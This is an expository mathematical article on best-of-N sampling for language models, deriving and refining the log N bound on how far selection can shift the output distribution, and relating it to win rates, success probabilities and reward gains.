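# Best-of-N selection and the logarithmic bound on optimization from selection alone

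## Generating candidates, choosing one, and counting optimization in bits

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a random process without changing the process. One draws N candidates, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Engineers use it mostly with language models, where the candidates are N answers to one prompt, and some call it rejection sampling or reranking.

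Best-of-N selection changes how often each possible output appears. This change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in information theory, is at most the logarithm of N. Sixteen candidates allow at most 4 bits of change, and raising that limit by one bit takes twice as many candidates. The result has also drawn interest outside engineering, because several writers on AI use bits to measure optimization in general, including optimization by minds and evolution. A limit on what selection can add therefore bears on where the rest of a capable system's performance comes from.

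### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it has just computed. Sixteen runs on the same question therefore produce sixteen different answers. Several recommend cold water and vinegar, a few ramble, and one recommends bleach, which would ruin the wool. A second program then gives each answer a score meant to track how helpful it is. The system returns the highest-scoring answer and discards the other fifteen.

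Selection involves a proposal distribution and a selector. The proposal distribution, which papers on language models also call the base policy or reference policy, gives the probability of every answer the model could write, and each run draws one candidate from it. The selector is any rule that returns one of the drawn candidates unaltered. In best-of-N, it returns the candidate with the highest score from a scorer, a function that assigns a number to each candidate. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) mentions majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, alongside best-of-N as a usual way to pick from a batch.

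The selector cannot repair a bad answer, so if all sixteen answers recommend bleach, the user gets one that does. The scores don't feed back into the generator, so all sixteen answers come from the same distribution. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between choosing and training in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*. In best-of-N, a reward model (a scorer trained from data) chooses among the outputs of "an unaltered base model", whereas supervised fine-tuning trains a new next-token predictor on good examples. Because the scorer and generator are separate, one can replace the scorer without changing the generator. This is why best-of-N comes up in arguments about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

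OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people said which of two answers they preferred, and used around 16,000 of them to train reward models to predict such preferences. To answer a question, they generated 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its parameters to raise the reward model's score, people preferred its answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. One reason Nakano and colleagues suggest for the difference is that each of the 64 attempts could visit different websites, and the reward model could evaluate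 the results with hindsight. A candidate can therefore be a whole session of searching, clicking and quoting that ends in an answer, as it was here.

### KL divergence, nats and bits

Anyone who ran best-of-16 on the rug question thousands of times would see a new distribution of answers, with helpful ones common and bleach rare. Write p(y) for the probability that the proposal distribution gives to an output y, and q(y) for the probability that the whole procedure returns y. The KL divergence of q from p is

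KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words: for each output, divide its new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average these logarithms according to how often the new procedure returns each output. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy model that makes the arithmetic easy. The model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin, and the scorer gives 1 the higher score. Best-of-2 returns 0 only if both draws are 0, which happens one time in four. The probability of 1 has gone from 1/2 to 3/4, a ratio of 1.5, and the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1/4, a ratio of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2 the divergence is

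0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189 bits.

With four draws, the result is 0 only one time in sixteen, and the divergence rises to 0.66 bits. More draws bring the divergence closer to 1 bit but never past it, because the probability of a 1 can at most double.

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits, and one bit corresponds to a factor of two in probability. The natural logarithm gives nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.718. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 0.189 bits above are 0.131 nats. Machine-learning papers mostly report nats, while the optimization literature discussed below tends to use bits.

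KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping them in the best-of-2 example gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131. For best-of-N, people use the order that averages over the selected process's outputs and measures how surprising those outputs would be to someone who expected the unselected process.

### How improbable was an outcome this good?

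Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of how probable each outcome would be without optimization. One adds up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the one the process achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that sum. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw improbabilities quickly become unwieldy. For example, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

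*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. Getting the second-best counts as 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair (2023) describes each bit as halving the remaining probability, so the median state has one bit and the state at the 75th percentile has two. The gaps in bits between successive outcomes can be very uneven. With three coin flips and a preference for more heads, three heads has probability 1/8 and scores 3 bits, but two heads scores only 1 bit, because half of all sequences have at least two heads.

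The measure's weak point is that it depends on the choice of baseline. Altair imagines a rocket that carries rock samples home to Earth from another planet. Their arrival counts as far more optimization if the baseline allows the samples to be anywhere between the two planets than if it already includes the fuel, launch site and trajectory. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that on this view learning how an agent works makes its results less optimized, and another argued that working out the right default distribution is the whole problem. The best reply in that exchange is that the measure is meant to condition on there being no optimizer and capture how surprising the result would then be. That defends the definition but leaves the choice of baseline open. More recent work also depends on this choice. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) proposes to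 measure intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of valid futures that would be unlikely under "passive dynamics", so someone still has to specify the passive dynamics.

Best-of-N largely avoids this difficulty because the proposal distribution is a natural baseline, with "no optimization" meaning taking the first draw. It also helps address a reader's objection under Yudkowsky's original post that the measure doesn't refer to the number of trials. That is true in general, and a lucky guess can score as highly as a long search. But in best-of-N the number of trials is known exactly, so one can ask how many bits of optimization N trials provide.

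### How far has the distribution moved?

In a 2022 OpenAI post about the mathematics of optimizing an imperfect objective, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao instead propose measuring optimization by the KL divergence from the starting distribution to the new one. In their first example, one keeps drawing until a sample falls in a chosen set that has probability s under the starting distribution. Every output in the set becomes 1/s times as likely as before, so every logarithm in the average equals log(1/s), and so does the KL divergence. If s is 1/16, that is 4 bits. If the chosen set is "everything at least as good as this outcome", the KL divergence equals Yudkowsky's number.

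Yudkowsky's measure and KL divergence give different results for best-of-N. If the proposal distribution covers so many answers that two draws never tie, a single draw with no selection lands at a random percentile. Because some draws are lucky, its average score on Yudkowsky's measure is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. The best of N draws averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N nats, or 4.9 bits for sixteen draws. The KL divergence is zero for the single draw and about 2.6 bits for the best of sixteen. The results differ because Yudkowsky's measure measures a single outcome, including luck, while KL divergence compares one procedure with another. The log N bound, 4 bits for sixteen draws, applies to the KL divergence.

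KL divergence doesn't take any preference ordering into account. A model that ended every answer with the same nonsense word would be far from its starting distribution but no better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that some changes raise KL divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve comparable optimization, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had seen the same thing in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. When they matched best-of-N and reinforcement learning on average reward, people judged the summaries to be about equally good, but the reinforcement-learning model had moved further from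 its starting distribution.

 
Within a single method the measure behaves well, and Gao and colleagues got clean trends from it.

### A formula and its correction

For best-of-N, KL divergence has a practical attraction: there is a formula for it that depends on N alone,

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N goes back at least to 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts by reinforcement learning against a reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty kept the model from collapsing onto a single style of output and from drifting into text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. They also tried best-of-N, which they describe as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", and to place it on the same scale they gave the formula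 in a footnote, without a proof. It put best-of-8 at 1.2 nats, best-of-64 at 3.2 and best-of-512 at 5.2, so each eightfold increase in samples added about 2 nats. Their reinforcement-learning models ranged from 1.8 to 19 nats.

Hilton and Gao reasoned that best-of-N does something like taking the top 1/N of the distribution, which gives roughly log N, and they gave the formula above as the exact answer. They attached the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, a language model violates this condition, because it chooses among a finite number of tokens at each step and every answer it can write has some positive probability. Even so, Gao and colleagues used the formula as an equality later in 2022 to put best-of-60,000 at about 10 nats, and Beirami and colleagues list six papers that state or use it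 as an equality.

Beirami and colleagues then proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. For the fair coin, the divergence stays below 1 bit however many draws one takes, while the formula grows without limit. Newer work uses the corrected result, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites it with a "less than or equal" sign. The correction doesn't weaken the argument that selection is limited, since that argument needs only an upper bound.

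### Who supplied the bits?

With 64 candidates, the largest WebGPT model gave answers that people preferred to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Choosing among 64 candidates can contribute at most 6 bits of optimization, however good the reward model is. But measured against random strings of letters, a fluent, relevant answer with references is improbable on the scale of Yudkowsky's Shakespeare example, and the model could write such answers before any selection. The generator therefore supplied far more of the optimization than the selector did. The generator's share is easy to overlook because fluent English seems obvious to us, and Yudkowsky notes that people give little credit for solutions their own minds find without noticeable effort.

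## Why choosing among N candidates adds at most log N nats

The limit of 6 bits for 64 candidates comes from a short calculation. In the simplest case, where a scorer ranks the draws and no two ever tie, the calculation gives the exact formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. A separate argument, which does not depend on scores, shows that no other way of choosing among N independent draws can move the distribution further.

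### The winner's percentile

Each possible answer to the rug question has a percentile u, the probability that a fresh draw from the proposal distribution scores no higher. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of draws. If ties never happen, the percentile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true for any model and any scorer, which is why the formula depends only on N.

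The best of N draws lies at or below percentile u only if all N draws do. Because the draws are independent, this has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile,

N · u^(N−1).

A single draw has a density of 1 at every percentile, so N·u^(N−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of answers at percentile u. With sixteen draws, the factor is 16 at the top, about 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 1/2048 at the median. Selection makes answers below roughly the 83rd percentile less likely.

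No factor exceeds N. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these factors over the winners, so it can't exceed log N. Working out the average gives the exact value:

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N − 1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The middle step splits the logarithm of the factor into log N and (N − 1) log u. The remaining integral is the average of log u over the winners, which is −1/N by integration by parts.

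The (N − 1)/N term, which approaches one nat as N grows, is subtracted because the winner often falls outside the top 1/N of the distribution. Sampling only from the top sixteenth would give a divergence of exactly log 16. The winner of best-of-16 falls outside the top sixteenth whenever all sixteen draws do, which happens 36% of the time.

| N | log N (nats) | Exact KL (nats) | log₂ N (bits) | Exact KL (bits) |
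|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 4 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 6 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 9.97 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 15.87 | 14.43 |

The first doubling, from one draw to two, adds only 0.28 bits, while later doublings add almost a full bit each. Going from 64 draws to 60,000 takes more than 900 times as much sampling and adds less than 7 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws. According to OpenAI's 2022 post, this slow growth is the main limitation of best-of-N, and the method is suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

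### Any rule for choosing

A selection rule doesn't have to score each answer separately. A panel of dry cleaners could read all sixteen answers, argue about them, and try the recipes on scraps of wool. In majority voting, an answer's standing depends on what else is in the batch. Some rule of this kind might get more out of the same draws than ranking them by a score.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, proved a limit that covers all of these. They allow a selection rule to depend "in any way" on the draws. Let A be any set of outputs, p(A) the probability that a single draw falls in it, and q(A) the probability that the returned output does. One of their lemmas shows that

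q(A) ≤ N · p(A).

If the returned output is in A, then for some j from 1 to N, draw j is in A and the selector chose it. Each of these N events has probability at most p(A), whatever the selector does, because event j requires draw j to be in A. Adding these bounds shows that the returned output is in A with probability at most N·p(A).

The set A can be a single output, so selection makes no output more than N times as likely. Every logarithm in the KL average is therefore at most log N, and so is the average. This proves the log N bound for every selector, no matter how much time or knowledge it has.

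The inequality for sets is much stricter than the bound on KL divergence that follows from it. A distribution can lie within log N nats of the proposal distribution even though selecting among N draws cannot come close to producing it. For example, suppose the model writes a certain excellent answer once in a billion attempts. A new distribution that returns this answer 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the proposal distribution is only 1.75 nats from it, less than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16. Yet sixteen draws can raise the answer's probability to at most sixteen in a billion, and reaching 10% by selection would take about 105 million draws.

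Block and Polyanskiy asked how many draws it takes to imitate a target distribution to within a total variation distance of ε, meaning that no set's probability is off by more than ε. If the target's KL divergence from the sampled distribution is D nats, a number of draws roughly exponential in D/ε is enough, and they construct targets that need about that many. The exponent contains D/ε instead of D because something rare can become much more probable even when the KL divergence is small, as with the one-in-a-billion answer.

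### The same formula for every selector

The count above gives a bound of log N, while best-of-N with continuous scores reaches only log N − (N − 1)/N. When the draws are independent, a cleverer selector can't close this gap, which is nearly one nat for large N, because several draws can land in the same set of outcomes and only one of them is selected.

The returned output can be in A only if at least one draw is in A. All N independent draws miss A with probability (1 − p(A))^N, so

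q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p(A))^N.

If a single sample falls in a set A with probability p(A), a selector choosing among N independent samples returns an answer in A with probability at most 1 − (1 − p(A))^N, which is always at most N·p(A). Suppose one answer in a hundred advises testing the vinegar on a hidden corner of the rug. For best-of-16, the simpler bound, N·p(A), is 16%, and the sharper one is 14.9%. The simpler bound is higher because it counts a batch once for each such answer it contains, although the selector can return only one. A selector that returns such an answer whenever the batch contains one reaches the sharper bound exactly.

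Turning this inequality into a bound on KL divergence requires combining the limits for all sets at once. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2010) provides a way to do this, using a curve F(t) that gives the largest q(A) among all sets with p(A) = t. The curve runs from 0 to 1. If selection changes nothing, F is a straight diagonal, and the more selection favors some outputs over others, the further F rises above the diagonal. Economists use a similar curve, the Lorenz curve, to show how unequally income is spread.

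The KL divergence depends only on the slope of the curve:

KL = ∫₀¹ F′(t) · log F′(t) dt.

Van Erven and Harremoës also prove that if one curve lies on or above another everywhere, its divergence is at least as large. They write the slopes of the lower curve as averages of the slopes of the higher one. Because x·log x is convex, averaging the slopes before applying this function cannot increase the integral.

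For any selector with N independent draws, the sharper inequality puts F(t) on or below the curve 1 − (1 − t)^N. (If a model has too few outputs to produce every value of t, one joins the available points with straight lines. These also stay below, because 1 − (1 − t)^N bends downward throughout.) The slope of this limiting curve is N(1 − t)^(N−1), which is the winner's density from before with u = 1 − t. Its integral is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N, and every selector obeys

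KL(q‖p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

Neither paper states this conclusion, which follows from combining their results. It means that no other selection rule moves the distribution further than best-of-N with continuous scores, given the same number of independent draws. A perfect judge and a poor one that ranks answers by length can both produce the full divergence, but they shift probability toward different answers.

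The same proof covers randomized selection rules. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-N, which picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(β × score of i). As β grows, this rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. At β = 0 it picks a candidate uniformly at random, so the output follows the proposal distribution. The log N limit holds for every β because soft best-of-N always returns one of the N draws.

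The log N bound can also be derived by treating the choice as a message. If the candidates are numbered from 1 to N, reporting the choice means sending one number, which takes at most log₂ N bits, or log N nats. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, uses this to limit how much the choice of a training run can reveal about the verifier, the program that checks answers. Someone who has seen eight finished runs learns at most three bits about the verifier from being told which run it scored highest. The paper notes that this does not limit the improvement, since a single bit can distinguish a perfect candidate from a poor one.

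The KL bound gives a smaller figure for an observer who sees only the chosen run. On average, this observer gains at most as much information about the verifier as the average KL divergence of the chosen run's distribution from the proposal distribution. If the eight runs are drawn independently of each other and of the verifier, all from one distribution, the limit is log 8 − 7/8 nats, or about 1.7 bits.

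### When the same answer comes up twice

Because a language model can write only finitely many answers, the formula overstates its divergence. To see why, as Beirami and colleagues do, lay the answers along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of score, worst on the left, and give each a segment as wide as its probability. A draw then amounts to picking a random point on the interval, and best-of-N returns the answer whose segment contains the rightmost of N points. If an answer's segment runs from a to b, best-of-N returns it with probability

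b^N − a^N.

Dividing by the width b − a gives the factor by which selection multiplies the answer's probability, which is the average of N·u^(N−1) across the segment. In the continuous calculation, the factor increased from left to right within the segment, and this variation added to the divergence. But all points in a segment stand for the same answer, so the output has no such variation. Replacing the varying factors with their average cannot increase the divergence, again because x·log x is convex. Summed over all answers, this makes log N − (N − 1)/N an upper bound on the divergence.

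A fair coin is the extreme example. Outcome 1 occupies the right half of the interval, where for N = 2 the factors run from 1 to 2 and average 1.5, the ratio found earlier. For any N the exact divergence is log 2 − h(2^(−N)), where h(x) = −x·log x − (1 − x)·log(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. At N = 16 the divergence is almost at its maximum of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives 1.84.

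How much this matters in practice depends on how often draws repeat. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most

2N(N − 1)δ nats.

They also prove a tighter bound, with δ replaced by the probability that two independent draws are identical. Since N draws contain N(N − 1)/2 pairs, this bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs in the batch. So if a batch almost never contains a repeat, the formula is nearly exact. If δ is one in a million, the error for sixteen draws is below 0.0005 nats. For 1,000 draws with the same δ, the bound is 2 nats, which is too loose to be useful, although the true error may be much smaller.

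The formula goes wrong soonest on short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested it with Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google, on four prompts chosen to show different behavior, including "What is the capital of France?" For questions like this, where a few answers take up much of the probability, the formula was clearly too high once N reached about twenty, because most of the extra draws repeated earlier answers.

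The divergence stops growing once N times the probability of the best answer is large, because nearly every batch then contains that answer and the selector returns it almost every time. If the model writes the best answer with probability ε, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε). The formula keeps rising with N, so its error grows roughly like log(Nε). For a model that chooses evenly among L answers, the divergence stops growing at around N = L.

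The divergence can also stop growing for a while and then resume. In one constructed example, Beirami and colleagues give the best of five outputs a probability of 1 in 10,000 and divide the rest equally among the other four. With 100 draws, the selector nearly always returns the second-best output, and the true divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The divergence stays near 1.4 nats until the number of draws gets close to the thousands and the best output begins to turn up. It eventually approaches log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

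### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence requires the probability and rank of every answer, which nobody has for a real language model. But the model does report the probability ε of the answer that best-of-N returned. Beirami and colleagues use it in an estimator:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^N · [log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] · log( [1 − (1 − ε)^N] / ε ).

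The estimator treats the returned answer as if it were the best one the model can write. It gives that answer a segment of width ε at the right end of the interval and treats everything to the left as continuous. The first term, with the square brackets, comes from the continuous part, and the rest comes from the returned answer. For four tosses of the fair coin, the formula gives 0.64 nats, the estimator gives 0.50, and the true divergence is 0.46.

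The estimator never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that d(ε) is an upper bound on the true divergence if ε is the probability of the best possible answer. If ε is instead the probability of the answer actually returned, they conjecture that d(ε) is an upper bound on average. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they proved it only for a simpler estimate, log([1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε), which is too high by almost a full nat when repeats are rare.

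On the Gemma prompts with dominant answers, the new estimator came much closer than the formula to the best upper bound available. The estimate can be noisy, because ε jumps by orders of magnitude between runs when a rare and very good answer appears in only some batches. One therefore has to average over several batches.

Published studies that used the formula to plot reward against KL divergence overestimated the divergence of best-of-N, so the method achieved its reward with less divergence than their plots suggest.

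### Ties, images and other measures of distance

Beirami and colleagues proved their theorem for a finite list of outputs that all have different scores. Real scorers often give different answers the same score, and some generators, such as image models, produce continuous outputs. Mroueh (2024) removed both restrictions with a different proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

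Mroueh starts from an exponential random variable, which can describe the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. An increasing function can turn this variable into a score with any distribution. Because the function preserves order, it turns the largest of N exponential variables into the largest of N scores. The KL divergence between the largest of N exponential variables and a single one is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. By the data-processing inequality, putting two random quantities through the same operation can't increase the KL divergence between them. The proof applies this first to turning exponentials into scores, then to turning scores back into answers.

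When each score belongs to one answer, the score identifies the answer. When several answers share a score, Mroueh requires only that some random procedure can recover the right mix of answers from the score, and that the same procedure works before and after selection. Breaking ties at random meets this condition. Breaking them by a preference, such as for the shorter answer, may not, but the argument for arbitrary selectors covers that case too.

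The formula is exact when the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. This happens if one can undo the operation, which here requires a different score for every output and a continuous, strictly increasing distribution of scores. OpenAI's condition that no single output has positive probability rules out repeated outputs, but it still allows a scorer that gives only pass or fail. With such a scorer and random tie-breaking, best-of-N behaves like the coin, and its divergence levels off at the logarithm of one over the pass rate as N grows.

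The same method gives limits for other measures of how far a distribution has moved. For total variation, the limit is (1/N)^(1/(N−1)) − (1/N)^(N/(N−1)), which is 0.25 for two draws and about 0.78 for sixteen. Best-of-16 can therefore change the frequency of any kind of answer by at most 78 percentage points. The change is largest when it raises the frequency from 17% to 95%.

The logarithmic growth depends on the choice of measure. Chi-squared divergence, the average squared change in relative probability, is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes Mroueh's limit to N − 1 − log N. For sixteen draws that is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual order. The swapped version is large because it averages over the original distribution, and selection has made most of that distribution's answers very rare.

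### Conditions on the draws

The proofs rest on a few conditions, and relaxing them has quite different effects.

The log N bound holds even if the draws depend on one another, because the count behind q(A) ≤ N·p(A) uses only the fact that each draw, taken alone, has distribution p. Subtracting (N − 1)/N from log N does require independence. If sixteen draws could be arranged so that exactly one always fell in each sixteenth of the score range, while each draw alone still looked like an ordinary sample, a selector could return an answer from the top sixteenth every time. It would then reach the full log 16, or 2.77 nats, instead of the 1.84 nats it reaches with independent draws. For any N, avoiding duplicates in this way can add at most one nat.

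The number of draws need not be fixed in advance. Drawing until a score reaches the top sixteenth takes sixteen draws on average and again gives a divergence of the full log 16 nats. Beirami and colleagues, who call this procedure rewind-and-repeat, found a way to measure its divergence by counting draws. For each run, they compute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), where M is the draw at which the run stops. The average of this sum over many runs is the divergence in nats.

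A similar bound holds for every stopping rule. The selector has to decide whether to make another draw before seeing it, so if it makes T draws on average, the expected number that land in a set of outputs A is T times p(A). The chance that at least one draw lands in A is no larger than that, so selection makes no output more than T times as likely, and the divergence is at most log T.

The bound requires the selector to return one of the draws unaltered. If the selector could edit the winning answer or combine the best parts of several, it could return text that the model would almost never write, and nothing in the proof would limit the divergence. The draws must also come from the same distribution. This condition fails when a system shows the model its earlier attempts and asks for a better one, because each new attempt then has its own proposal distribution. Blockwise best-of-N chooses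 among partial answers as the model writes them, so the bound applies once per block instead of once per answer.

The last condition is that any outside information used in selection must not correlate with the draws. The selector can use any knowledge of the question, including the correct answer, because that affects only which draw it picks. But suppose the model has access to a good cleaning manual on some days and not on others, and someone reports results only from the days with the manual. The answers on those days come from a better distribution than the overall one, so an answer can be more than sixteen times as likely to be returned as it is under the overall distribution. The bound still holds relative to the distribution on days with the manual.

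Unreported choices cause the same problem in experiments. *Participation Trophies* excludes from its three-bit limit any information that enters when researchers report full scores or use the correct answers to choose their procedure before the final selection. A team that runs best-of-16 ten times and publishes only the best of the ten winners has in effect run best-of-160. Its limit is 7.3 bits, but a reader would calculate 4 bits from the sixteen samples mentioned in the write-up.

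## What a given number of nats buys

The best of 1,000 draws comes from a distribution at most 5.91 nats from the proposal distribution. Someone deciding how many draws to take also needs to know how often the selected answer will be right, how often it will beat the first draw, and how much higher it will score. The answers below assume that the scorer ranks candidates by the true objective, so they are upper limits on what selection can achieve.

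### The chance of success

Call the outputs that count as success the target set, and let s be the probability that one draw lands in it. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N reaches the limit for any selector and succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)^N.

Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem once in a hundred attempts. Then 69 attempts give an even chance of finding a solution, and 1,000 attempts fail to produce one only 0.004% of the time. If the success rate s is instead 2^(−30), about one in a billion, success is as unlikely as correctly predicting thirty coin tosses. A thousand attempts raise the chance of success to about one in 1.07 million, and an even chance would take 744 million attempts.

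In the hard case, selection multiplies the chance of success by almost exactly 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the number of bits selection adds, here 9.97. In the easy case, the factor can't exceed 100 because a probability can't exceed 1, so selection adds at most 6.64 bits. The first 100 draws add 6.0 bits, and the other 900 add the rest.

KL divergence gives the opposite ranking if the scorer only reports pass or fail and the selector breaks ties at random. Best-of-1,000 moves the distribution by about 4.6 nats on the easy problem but only about five millionths of a nat on the hard one. KL divergence averages over what the selector returns, and on the hard problem that is almost always a random failure, because nearly every batch contains only failures.

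If the scorer also ranked the failures, with no ties, the divergence would be the full 5.91 nats on both problems. On the hard problem, nearly all of it would come from ranking some failures above others, and the chance of success would still be one in 1.07 million.

### Beating a single draw

Many evaluations of language models report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-N against a single draw is at most

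N/(N + 1).

If we draw N + 1 answers and give N to the selector and one to its opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the selector holds the best one, and wins, with probability N/(N + 1). Two draws give a win rate of 67%, sixteen give 94%, and a thousand give 99.9%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few draws. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 adds 2.7 nats but raises the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

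Ties lower the win rate, since a tie counts as half a win. If nine out of ten draws are "Paris" for a question about the capital of France, no amount of selection can raise the win rate above 55%. But when repeats are rare, the win-rate formula is much more reliable than the one for KL divergence. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, Beirami and colleagues' bounds allow an error of up to 2 nats in the divergence of best-of-1,000, but only 0.05 percentage points in its win rate.

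These win rates are measured by the scorer's own ranking. The limit for best-of-64 is 98.5%, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers 68% of the time, because its reward model only approximated their preferences.

Best-of-N can reach the same win rate as rewind-and-repeat with fewer nats, but it needs more draws. With its threshold at the top sixteenth, rewind-and-repeat wins 96.9% of the time, takes sixteen draws on average, and moves the distribution by 2.77 nats. Best-of-N needs 31 draws to match that win rate but moves the distribution by only 2.47 nats. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N suits preserving the original model's behavior, while rewind-and-repeat is better for getting the most reward from a fixed amount of compute.

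### Scores with light tails

A win rate measures how often one response outscores another, but not by how much. The margin depends on the shape of the score distribution, especially its upper tail.

Mroueh limits the gain with an inequality that follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan. For any score r and any positive number λ,

λ · E_q[r] ≤ KL(q‖p) + log E_p[e^(λr)],

where E_p and E_q are averages under the proposal distribution and the selected one. The last term depends only on the proposal distribution, and it is large if very high scores are not too rare. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this term equals λμ + λ²σ²/2. Subtracting λμ and dividing by λ gives

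E_q[r] − μ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This is true for every positive λ, and the right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. The gain in average score is therefore at most

σ · √(2·KL).

The same result appears in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018), which notes that such inequalities are useful when one doesn't know in advance which function to control. Here, that means the limit applies to every normally distributed score with the same standard deviation, whatever it measures.

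For best-of-1,000, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and the actual average gain is 3.24. For best-of-1,000,000, the limit is 5.06 and the average gain is 4.86. So if helpfulness scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of a thousand answers averages about 82 and the best of a million about 99. The second thousandfold increase in sampling adds half as much as the first. Doubling the gain of best-of-1,000 would take more than ten billion draws.

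Aminian and colleagues also give a square-root limit for bounded scores, with the range in place of the standard deviation. They cite experiments in which the true reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If scores run from 0 to 100, the gain is at most 100·√(KL/2), which is 96 points for best-of-16. This limit is very loose, since the average would rise by only 44 points, from 50 to 94, if scores were spread evenly over the range. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds* gives a version that uses both the range and the variance, which is tighter when most scores lie close together.

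### Scores with heavy tails

Some quantities, such as incomes and city sizes, have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. They roughly follow Pareto distributions, in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a power of x. If a score follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a draw exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, and a single draw averages 2. The best of N draws averages about √(πN), which is 56 for a thousand draws and 1,772 for a million. A few enormous scores raise these averages above the median, which is 38 for the best of a thousand.

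| Draws | KL (nats) | Success if s = 1% | Success if s = 2^(−30) | Win rate | Normal score: gain | Pareto score: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1 in 1.07 billion | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 1 in 67 million | 94.1% | 1.77σ | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.996% | 1 in 1.07 million | 99.9% | 3.24σ | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | about 100% | 1 in 1,074 | 99.9999% | 4.86σ | 1,772 |

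The KL column assumes scores without ties. With a normal score, each additional nat raises the average by less than the one before. With the Pareto score, each additional nat multiplies the average by about 1.65 once N is large, so later nats raise it by more.

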